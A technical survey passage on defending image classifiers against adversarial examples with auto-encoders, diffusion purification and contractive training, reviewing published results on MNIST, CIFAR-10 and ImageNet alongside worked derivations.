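Meng and Chen also tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the reformer. They removed the detectors for this test because the attack could handle only one network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 0%. They then trained eight auto-encoders, with a penalty in the objective for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each use. Accuracy rose to about 81%. This is roughly the accuracy expected if an attack on one auto-encoder succeeds only when MagNet picks that one, since MagNet otherwise gets about 92.5% right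 and $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$. The experiment shows that an attack on one auto-encoder rarely works on another, but it doesn't cover an attacker who optimises against all eight together. MagNet performed poorly in later tests with informed attackers.

### Classifying by the best reconstruction

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) thought that cleaning had a basic flaw because it leaves the original classifier in place. Many adversarial examples still look like normal data to people, so cleaning may not change them much. The classifier also remains as easy to fool as before, so an attacker only has to find an input that it misclassifies after cleaning.

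They therefore dropped the separate classifier and trained one variational auto-encoder for each of the ten digits. To classify an image $x$, their model asks how well each decoder $G_c$ can reproduce it. Up to a constant, the score for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|^2 - D(z)\Big],$$

where $D(z)$ penalises codes that are unusual for the class, and the highest score wins. The encoder plays no part at this stage, because it is itself a network that an attacker could fool. The model instead tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, keeps the best, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent.

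Such scores can change only gradually. We can first ignore $D$ and suppose that the correct decoder can produce an image at distance $a$ from $x$, while no other decoder can get closer than $d$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, so the predicted class cannot change if $\epsilon < (d-a)/2$. With $D$ included, Schott and colleagues calculate an average guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius of 0.69 on the MNIST test set, provided that the search finds the best code.

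They also attacked the model directly, with knowledge of how it worked. One attack, built for this model, repeatedly blends the image with the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong class. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST, counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. "Rounded" means the model first sets every pixel to pure black or white.

| Model | Clean | $\ell_2$ up to 1.5 | $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
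|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarial training for $\ell_\infty$ | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Best reconstruction | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Best reconstruction, rounded | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The 80% and 78% are the most impressive figures, since adversarial training does far worse on both. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the model fails almost completely without rounding. Much of the 77% with rounding probably comes from the rounding itself. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across the 0.5 threshold, and rounding raises even an ordinary network from 0% to 64%.

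The perturbed images that fool the best-reconstruction models often look to people like something between two digits, which is how a model that represented digits should fail. But the search over codes also prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues admit that this may have given their model an unfair advantage. The approach also depends heavily on a good model of the data, and in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 it reached only 54% accuracy before any attack.

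### Denoising the hidden layers

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) moved the cleaning step inside the classifier because photographs are hard to model pixel by pixel. They expected the data manifold to be flatter in the hidden layers, which would make departures from it easier for a small auto-encoder to detect. A fortified layer takes the layer's activations $h$, adds Gaussian noise, passes the result through a denoising auto-encoder, and sends the output to the next layer.

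In this design, the defender has to account for the attack during training. The classifier and its auto-encoders train together on clean images and adversarial versions of them, and the auto-encoders are trained to map the activations of an adversarial image back to those of the clean one. Lamb and colleagues used the same attacks, with the same settings, in training and testing.

The attacker had full access to the network, including the auto-encoders. Under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, accuracy on MNIST was 98.09%, compared with 96.98% for adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 77.90%. The CIFAR-10 test used the fast gradient sign method, a much weaker, single-step attack. Accuracy rose from 79.34% to 81.80% with auto-encoders in the hidden layers, but only to 79.77%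 with one at the input.

These gains are small, and two details make them look smaller. On MNIST, against the single-step attack, the fortified network scored 97.97%. Without the term that trains the auto-encoders on adversarial images, it scored 96.46%, and a network with the extra layers but no reconstruction objective scored 96.47%, so reconstructing clean activations added nothing measurable. Lamb and colleagues also found that plain adversarial training reached 99.2% on this test once they changed the activation function, and concluded that their own baselines and earlier published ones had been too weak.

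Lamb and colleagues also discuss a theoretical limit. Other researchers had proved that, for an artificial task with two concentric shells of points, adversarial examples can lie exactly on the data manifold. An auto-encoder that only restores clean data has nothing to correct in such examples. Lamb and colleagues suggest that training on adversarial examples could help, because it also teaches the auto-encoder to move away from points that are hard to classify.

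### A cleaner that trains on some attacks and faces others

A cleaning model that has to train on attacks should ideally also handle attacks it did not train on. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, designed an "adversarial noise removing network" to do this. The network is an auto-encoder placed in front of the classifier, with additions to its training.

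1. The encoder maps adversarial images from two known attacks to codes.
2. A second network, the attack discriminator, tries to tell from a code which attack produced the image. The encoder trains to make this impossible, so that the code drops whatever is peculiar to one attack.
3. A further term pulls the codes for each attack towards the same Gaussian distribution. Zhou and colleagues added it for attacks that differ a lot from the known ones.
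4. The decoder rebuilds the clean image. Another discriminator penalises reconstructions that it can distinguish from real images, since squared error alone tends to give blurred ones.

In the main MNIST experiment, both known attacks were versions of projected gradient descent. The attacker targeted the undefended classifier, which got every image wrong under the attacks mentioned here. With the cleaning network, the error rate was 2.38% for AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, 16.75% for an attack that alters a limited set of pixels, and 9.08% for an attack that bends the image slightly. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 38.94%, 35.49% and 36.81%.

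So the network handles unfamiliar attacks to a useful degree. AutoAttack is a weak example of this, because Zhou and colleagues observe that its perturbations look similar to those of projected gradient descent. The bending attack is a better example. When they added it to the training, the error rate for bending attacks fell from 9.08% to 6.52%, but the error rate for projected gradient descent rose from 1.85% to 3.66%. They advise choosing training attacks that roughly cover those expected in use, so the defender still has to guess the kind of attack.

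Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the cleaning network. On MNIST, the error rate under projected gradient descent aimed at a chosen wrong label rose from 1.29% to 58.52%. An older cleaning network's error rate was only slightly higher, at 62.50%, when attackers knew it.

### Cleaning by diffusion

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, went back to training on clean images alone, with a much stronger model of them. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It is a close relative of the denoising auto-encoder. By Alain and Bengio's result, a network that can denoise also supplies the score, and a diffusion model learns the score at many noise levels instead of one. (It doesn't produce a compact code for a classifier to use.)

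The method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the adversarial image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The time $t^*$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The aim is to drown the perturbation in random noise, which the model knows how to remove. DiffPure then runs time backwards in steps of length $\Delta t$:

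$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2\,s(x,t)\big]\,\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z.$$

Here $s(x,t)$ is the network's estimate of the score at the current noise level, $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. With $\Delta t = 0.001$ and $t^* = 0.1$, this takes 100 steps. The gradual process produces one of many possible clean images, so the classifier receives a sharp image rather than the blurred average of them that a single denoising step would return.

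### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object in the photograph along with it. The two-dimensional ellipse from the previous section, with variance 1 along its wide axis and 0.01 along its thin one, shows both effects. For Gaussian data centred on 0, Nie and colleagues give the exact result of the reverse process, from which it follows that DiffPure multiplies each coordinate, on average, by

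$$\frac{v}{v+s}, \qquad s = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the data along that axis. This is the same factor as for a single denoising step with noise of variance $s$.

| Noise $s$ | Share kept on the thin axis | Share kept on the wide axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

Suppose the position along the wide axis determines the class. With $s = 0.01$, half of an off-manifold push remains. With $s = 10$, the push is removed, along with most of the information about the class, and the output is close to a random new draw from the data. A level around 0.1 works well here only because the ellipse is much wider than it is thick.

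Nie and colleagues prove two general results about this trade-off. As noise increases, the distribution of noisy adversarial images never moves further from that of noisy clean images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s.$$

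The perturbation is $\epsilon_a$, the two $C$s are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The bound holds with high probability and quantifies the danger of too much noise. But it is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure does nothing, and the result about distributions gives no rate. The evidence that a moderate noise level works well therefore comes from experiments.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. In one comparison, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. The best $t^*$ also depended on the attack, so a defender who knows nothing about the attack has to choose a compromise value. The main results use 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.075 for $\ell_2$ attacks, and an attack that bends the image needed about 0.15.

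### DiffPure's original results

The attacker in these experiments knew about the purification. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack with gradients that passed through all the denoising steps, and averaged them over 20 random runs because the added noise makes every run different. This took so much computation that they limited most tests to 512 images.

On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. The strongest support for attack-independent cleaning is a CIFAR-10 test of one DiffPure setting against three kinds of attack. Its accuracy was 70.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 70.9% under $\ell_2$ attacks and 55.0% under attacks that bend the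 image. A classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

A further experiment compared diffusion with an ordinary auto-encoder as the cleaning model for detecting eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The attack used approximate gradients for the cleaning step. With a large variational auto-encoder as the cleaner, accuracy was 99.43% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. With DiffPure, which destroys fine detail and then generates a replacement, accuracy was 93.77% and 90.63%, respectively. One likely explanation for the difference is that an auto-encoder good enough to preserve every detail of a face also preserves the perturbation.

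Randomness strongly affected robustness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the reverse process with a deterministic version, using the same diffusion model, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggest that deterministic paths are easier to attack. It is hard to tell from this result how much the noise removes perturbations and how much it only hinders the attacker. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) later re-examined how to attack such defences.

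Researchers have since tried to reduce the trade-off by guiding the reverse process with the input image, so that more noise can be added without losing the object. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two such methods. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes effective guidance as the focus of current research, but notes that it lacks basic evaluations and recommended settings. Because the guide is the adversarial image itself, strong guidance may bring back part of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues also report that their method is too slow for real-time use and cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colours.

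## The view that robustness reaches only as far as the training data

Training lowers an auto-encoder's error on the inputs it is trained on, and the objective has no term for any others. Sceptics conclude that nothing in the training makes an auto-encoder likely to succeed on unfamiliar inputs, though they can accept that it sometimes does.

### Where the objective applies

The denoising objective averages the reconstruction error over corrupted training images. An input that the corruption process almost never produces has almost no weight in this average, so two networks with the same training error can treat it quite differently.

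This leaves more of the input space open than one might expect. Suppose a denoising auto-encoder for MNIST trains with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ in each of the 784 pixels. The squared length of the noise averages $784\sigma^2$, so its length is close to $28\sigma = 2.8$, and it varies by only about 0.07 from one draw to the next. Practically every corrupted image therefore lies between 2.5 and 3.1 from its clean original. The undamaged digit, at distance 0, is not among the training inputs. Neither is the same digit with noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, which lies about 8.4 away. The network may well behave sensibly at both distances, since trained networks tend to vary smoothly, but the objective doesn't require it. (A real network has to match Alain and Bengio's ideal denoiser only where training inputs fall.)

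The decoder also imposes a limit, because it can't accurately rebuild an image outside the range of its outputs, however good the search for a code. In *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) review methods that restore a damaged image by searching for the code whose decoded image fits it best, much as Schott and colleagues' digit classifier does. They consider generative models, including variational auto-encoders, useful when the image to be recovered belongs to the training distribution. If no 7 in the training set has a bar through it, a purifier may remove the bar from a legitimate 7. Some later methods let the result differ from the decoder's output in a few places. This would preserve the bar, but presumably it would also preserve an adversarial perturbation that changes only a few pixels.

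### Weights that receive no gradient

Some weights in an encoder may not train at all. Suppose pixel $j$ is 0 in every training image, like a corner pixel that no digit reaches. Entry $i$ of the code depends on the weighted sum $a_i = \sum_k W_{ik}x_k + b_i$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,x_j = 0$$

for every training image. Gradient descent therefore never changes $W_{ij}$, which keeps the random value it had before training. The training error gives no hint of the problem, because the weight always multiplies zero.

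Suppose a dirty scanner brightens the corners at test time. If the starting weights came from a Gaussian with variance $1/784$, a common choice, each is about 0.036 in size. When 100 pixels that were always black turn white, their random weights partly cancel, and $a_i$ typically moves by $\sqrt{100/784} \approx 0.36$. An attacker who knows the weights can move $a_i$ by about 1.4 by brightening only the 50 or so pixels with positive weights. The decoder may still output black corners, since it has learned to do that for every image. But the change in the code may alter the rest of the digit, and it directly affects any classifier that uses the code.

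Adding Gaussian noise to the input during training can fix this. The noise makes the corner pixel non-zero, and because it doesn't help to rebuild the digit, training pushes the pixel's weight towards 0. Masking noise only sets pixels to 0, so it doesn't change a corner pixel that is already 0. The weights from such pixels therefore stay untrained in a denoising auto-encoder that uses masking noise, as they do in an ordinary auto-encoder.

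Weight decay also shrinks the otherwise untrained weights of a pixel that is always black. It multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, less than 1% of the starting value is left after 50,000 steps. The contractive penalty shrinks these weights too, because it contains $W_{ij}^2$ whether or not the pixel ever varies. If the decoder shares the encoder's weights, the reconstruction error also changes them, but towards values that keep the pixel black, which need not be small.

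Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a more general version for classifiers. They assume that the data fill only a flat subspace of the input space, and that training changes only the first of the network's two layers. The part of each weight vector perpendicular to the data then stays at its starting value. Let the input have $d$ dimensions, $\ell$ of them perpendicular to the data, and let $k$ of the $m$ hidden units be active. With high probability, the gradient of the classifier's output in the perpendicular directions has a length of at least

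$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half of the units are active and half of the directions are empty, this is about 0.35 for a network of any size. With enough empty directions, moving along a single direction can change the predicted class of any input, and the sign of the step depends on the class. For inputs near the classifier's margin, the step needed is small compared with the input.

Melamed and colleagues also show that weight decay and smaller starting weights reduce the gradient. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made attacks perpendicular to the data harder but had almost no effect on attacks along the data.

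Real images fit the assumption only roughly. On MNIST, Melamed and colleagues find that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 for 95%. Most of the other directions have little variance, but it isn't zero, so the weights along them get small gradients. The proof doesn't extend to curved manifolds, which they leave as an open problem. Convolutional encoders reuse their weights at every position in the image, so a corner pixel has no weights of its own, and the filters stay untrained only along patterns that no patch of any training image contains. The example best fits the fully connected encoders of the early experiments.

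### Variation that only labels can rule out

Even training data with complete coverage would not determine which changes a code should ignore. An ordinary auto-encoder trained on street photographs, some of them foggy, has to rebuild the fog along with the street, so its code must record how foggy the scene is. If engineers added the fog themselves and kept the clear photographs as targets, the same network would learn to remove it. The input pixels might be almost identical in the two cases, but in the second the engineers already knew that fog was irrelevant and chose the targets accordingly. Those targets would be wrong for a system that reports the weather.

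Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, separate the two issues for classifiers in general. They describe perturbations by a distribution $Q$ over disturbed versions of each input, and one of their basic measures of robustness is the probability that the prediction stays the same. By this measure, a classifier that always answers "7" is perfectly robust. To get from stability to accuracy, they also need to know how often the perturbation changes the true label. If the classifier has accuracy $\alpha$ on clean inputs, the true label changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the prediction changes with probability $\delta$, then

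$$\text{accuracy on perturbed inputs} \;\ge\; \alpha - \varepsilon - \delta.$$

With 95% clean accuracy, 2% changed labels and 10% changed predictions, at least 83% of the answers are still correct.

Training without labels can help lower $\delta$, since making a code stable requires only inputs and perturbations, but it gives no information about $\varepsilon$. A 6 rotated by five degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. An encoder trained to ignore all rotation would have a very stable code that mixed 6s and 9s, and the mistake would not show up in its reconstruction error if the targets were upright digits chosen without regard to class.

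 No choice of architecture removes this limit, because the missing information is not in the unlabelled inputs.

### A denoiser at the wrong noise level

A small calculation shows what happens when the noise has a familiar form but an unfamiliar strength. Let the clean data be single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the training noise have variance 0.1. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the best denoiser multiplies its input by $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$. If it later meets noise of variance $s$, its mean squared error is

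$$(1-0.909)^2 + 0.909^2\,s \;\approx\; 0.008 + 0.826\,s.$$

The first term comes from shrinking the clean value and the second from the noise that gets through. At $s = 1$ the error is about 0.83. A denoiser fitted to the new noise level would multiply its input by 0.5 and have an error of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$.

| Noise variance met in use | Fitted to variance 0.1 | Fitted to the actual variance | Input left alone |
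|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.27 | 0.91 | 10.00 |

The mismatch does harm when the noise is very weak or very strong. With very weak noise, the denoiser is worse than no denoiser because it shrinks values that were nearly right. With very strong noise, it is worse than ignoring the input and always answering 0, which has an error of 1. In between, the benefit fades gradually.

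When training on both noise levels, with half of the inputs at variance 0.1 and half at variance 1, the best single multiplier is about 0.645. This lowers the error at the higher level to 0.54 but raises the error at the lower level from 0.09 to 0.17.

These numbers are close to a worst case, because a single input value gives hardly any clue to how noisy it is. A value of 1.5 could be an unusual clean value or an ordinary one with noise added. An image has many pixels, so a network could judge the strength of the noise from the speckle in a patch of plain sky and adjust its correction to match.

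### Evidence from classifiers

In several experiments, researchers have trained a network on one kind of disturbance and tested it on another. The four described here all used classifiers, so they apply to auto-encoders only by analogy. A denoising auto-encoder has to reconstruct every pixel rather than predict one label, and may learn more from each noisy image.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that robustness to one distortion transferred very little to others. They trained networks like ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday categories, where guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But although salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike to people, a network trained on the first did no better than chance on the second,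 which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. Even when they trained on eight kinds of image but left out one of these two noises, accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%, compared with above 70% for a network trained on it.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much more encouraging result from plain Gaussian noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding noise to half of the images. On ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%). Noise strength mattered a lot. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and mixing five weaker levels gave only 45.2%.

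Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the far more severe noise in the earlier experiments. But Geirhos and colleagues also trained from scratch and on fewer classes, which may have contributed. Either way, the result rules out a crude version of the coverage view, in which training on noise can help only with noise.

A better version would measure how similar the training disturbances are to those in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, do this with the last hidden layer of a classifier trained without the disturbances in question. They represent an image transformation $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ that it causes in that layer. The distance between a set $\mathbb{A}$ of training transformations (augmentations) and a corruption $c$ is then

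$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|.$$

The view includes this minimum because a few similar training examples greatly improve robustness. In a test with impulse noise, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple edits, such as shifting or rotating the image. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error was lower when the distance between the training edits and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was poor for brightness. Training on shifts helped with motion blur even though no training image was blurred, because superimposed shifted copies of an image resemble motion blur.

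They then built a second ImageNet test set from ten corruptions as dissimilar as possible from those in ImageNet-C, and chose the severities so that both sets were equally hard for an ordinarily trained network. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
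| AugMix (several edits blended together) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Rusak and colleagues' adversarially learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage falls from 8.8 points to 1.1 and the learned noise's falls from 9.3 to 3.8, while the broadest scheme keeps more than half of its gain. Five other robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation show no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

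Mintun and colleagues provide the best evidence for the coverage view because they measured similarity separately from error. Without such a measure, one could call any corruption "covered" once a network had handled it, and the view would be impossible to refute. The measure is imperfect, though. It gives a large distance between impulse noise and a new noise corruption that resembles it, and every augmentation scheme improved performance on that corruption. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) repeats the warning about overfitting to particular corruptions and uses the dissimilar corruptions in its own experiments.

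Training coverage also matters for noise that the defender adds. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compares defences that add noise to a classifier's input, weights or hidden layers, or compress the input. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, disturbing the input at test time raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 85%, and the strength of the disturbance mattered more than its type. Against adaptive attacks, these defences gave almost no robustness unless the network had trained with the same disturbances. In one case, adding a little noise to the weights at test time reduced accuracy to chance, and restoring it required training with the noise.

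### Denoisers without additive constants

The best reply to the coverage argument is that a network's design can help it generalize beyond its training inputs. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that is more direct evidence than the classifier experiments because it uses denoisers.

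They first confirmed the problem. Standard denoising networks worked well at the noise levels in their training data and very badly at higher ones. For a given noisy image $y$, the output of a network with rectified linear units (which replace negative values by 0) has the form

$$f(y) = A_y\,y + b_y,$$

where the matrix $A_y$ and the vector $b_y$ depend on which units are active. Within the training range, $b_y$ was small. Beyond it, $b_y$ grew explosively as performance collapsed.

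Mohan and colleagues therefore removed every additive constant from the network. Rectified linear units satisfy $\max(0,\alpha z) = \alpha\max(0,z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, and so does multiplication by weights, so the whole network now satisfies

$$f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y).$$

Both networks were trained on noise with standard deviations from 0 to 10, for pixel values from 0 to 255. At a standard deviation of 90, the altered network still performed about as well as the best denoisers, while the standard version failed. The same contrast appeared in four architectures.

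The scaling rule suggests why. Write $x$ for the clean image and $n$ for noise of standard deviation 90. Then

$$f(x+n) = 9\,f\!\left(\frac{x}{9}+\frac{n}{9}\right),$$

and $n/9$ has a standard deviation of 10, which is within the training range. The network treats a very noisy photograph like a faint photograph with familiar noise. Photographs contain plenty of faint detail, so this is probably much less of a novelty. The noise that DiffPure adds does something comparable for an unfamiliar perturbation.

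Scaling can't be the whole explanation. The denoiser that multiplies by 0.909 also obeys the rule, and it did badly at the wrong noise level. The networks have an advantage because $A_y$ changes with the image. As the noise grows, they average over larger areas and keep fewer directions of the input. Mohan and colleagues found that the effective number of directions kept, $D$, falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. Since the clean image lies almost entirely within those directions, the error is mostly the noise that remains in them:

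$$\text{error} \;\approx\; \sigma^2 D \;\propto\; \sigma.$$

Tripling $\sigma$ therefore triples the squared error, which would increase ninefold if the set of directions were fixed. Mohan and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their networks generalise so well, though they know that the constants prevent such generalisation.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) later applied the idea throughout a more modern network, which removes Gaussian noise of unknown strength from colour images. Except for one version of an older network, its competitors either need the noise level as an extra input or are 15 to 39 times larger.

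This design mainly handles changes in the strength of the noise. It also handles changes in the type of noise a little, since networks trained on Gaussian noise did well on uniform noise, where Geirhos and colleagues' classifiers had failed after training on salt-and-pepper noise. But Mohan and colleagues measured the quality of the restored images and did not test codes as features for a classifier. In preliminary experiments on images that were both blurred and noisy, removing the constants helped with new noise levels at a fixed blur, but not with new amounts of blur. The scaling rule does not help with blur because making an image fainter weakens its noise but does not change the width of its blur.

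## Whether the gains survive an attacker who knows the auto-encoder

An attacker who knows a defence can search for inputs that its training did not cover. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested auto-encoders against such an attacker on MNIST digits. Their auto-encoders removed most perturbations aimed at the classifier that took their output, but the auto-encoder and classifier together were easier to fool than the classifier alone.

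### Cleaning adversarial digits

Gu and Rigazio trained four digit classifiers and attacked each one with full knowledge of its weights. They tuned the attack to fool the classifier on at least 99% of images with as little distortion as possible, rather than setting a fixed limit on distortion. They calculated distortion from the average squared change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

They then trained four auto-encoders, one on adversarial examples from each classifier, to turn adversarial images back into the original digits and leave clean digits unchanged. They tested each auto-encoder on new adversarial examples from all four classifiers. The classifiers' error rates fell from about 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%. The auto-encoders worked better on examples made for the same classifier as their training examples. On examples made for the convolutional network, the error rate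 was 2.6% with the auto-encoder trained on that network's examples and 7.6% to 8.3% with the other three.

A denoising auto-encoder trained only on Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, brought the error rates down to between 4.9% and 11.5%. This counts against a strict version of the coverage view, since its training contained no adversarial examples at all. (With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rates were 10.0% to 16.3%, so the strength of the noise mattered here too.)

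But in all of these tests, the attacker targeted only the classifier. When Gu and Rigazio then attacked the auto-encoder and the classifier as a single network, they needed an average distortion of only 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. The denoising auto-encoder had the same weakness.

One of the four classifiers used 400 auto-encoder features instead of raw pixels, so it is a small test of the view that such features are stable. When attacked alone, it took slightly more distortion to fool than the others did (0.098, against 0.084 to 0.095), but the attack still fooled it on 99.6% of images.

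### Why the combination is easier to attack

An auto-encoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the final answer. Let $m$ be the classifier's margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and let $w$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the classifier's input. To first order, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has length

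$$\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|}.$$

With an auto-encoder $r$ in front, whose Jacobian at $x$ is $J_r$, it becomes

$$\frac{m(r(x))}{\|J_r^\top w\|},$$

where $w$ is now the gradient at $r(x)$. If $r$ simply projected images onto a flat manifold, $J_r^\top w$ could never be longer than $w$. The combination would then be at least as hard to attack, unless the reconstruction itself had a smaller margin or a steeper classifier around it. Since the opposite happened, the trained auto-encoders must have magnified some small changes in the input, or moved digits to places where the classifier was easier to fool.

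The auto-encoder's training did little to protect against an attacker who knows the auto-encoder. Reconstruction error counts all pixels equally, so closing the left side of a 3 adds little error even though it turns the digit into an 8. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the auto-encoder has more "blind spots" with respect to the classification because it was trained without knowledge of the classification task. It was also trained only on clean digits and adversarial examples for the classifier alone, which left the new attack free to use other inputs.

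### Deep Contractive Networks

Gu and Rigazio concluded that stability has to be part of the classifier's own training. Their Deep Contractive Network applies the penalty of the contractive auto-encoder to a classifier. Ideally, the penalty would limit how fast the final output $y$ changes with the input $x$, but this was expensive to compute, so they penalised each layer separately:

$$\text{classification error} + \sum_j \lambda_j \left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|,$$

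where $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $h_0 = x$. By the chain rule, $\partial y/\partial x$ is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm cannot exceed the product of their norms. Keeping every layer insensitive therefore keeps the whole network insensitive, although it also restricts what the network can learn.

The table compares the distortion needed to fool each system, with the system's percentage error on clean digits in brackets. The attacker had full knowledge in every case.

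| Classifier | Alone | Behind an auto-encoder | Deep Contractive Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 (1.8) | 0.049 (2.1) | 0.107 (2.3) |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 (1.6) | 0.051 (1.9) | 0.102 (2.0) |
| 400 auto-encoder features | 0.098 (2.0) | 0.043 (2.1) | 0.106 (2.0) |
| Convolutional | 0.095 (0.9) | 0.038 (1.1) | 0.106 (1.2) |

The penalty raised the required distortion by 8% to 27% and added at most half a percentage point to the clean error. This is a modest improvement over the separate auto-encoder, since the attack still fooled every contractive network on all images. Much of the gain was also possible without the penalty. For the network with two layers of 200 units, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training raised the required distortion to 0.099, almost as much as the penalty did, with the same clean error.

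### How much a cleaner has to remove

Digits are an easy case for a denoiser. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested how well an unrealistically good denoiser would work on photographs. They attacked the classifier ResNet-152, which has 79% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, using full access to its parameters. Because they knew each perturbation exactly, they could remove a chosen share of it without changing the original photograph.

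Under a single-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, accuracy was 11%. Deleting half of the perturbation had almost no effect, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only to 17%. At a limit of 1/255, deleting 80% still left accuracy nearly 30 percentage points below its level on unperturbed inputs.

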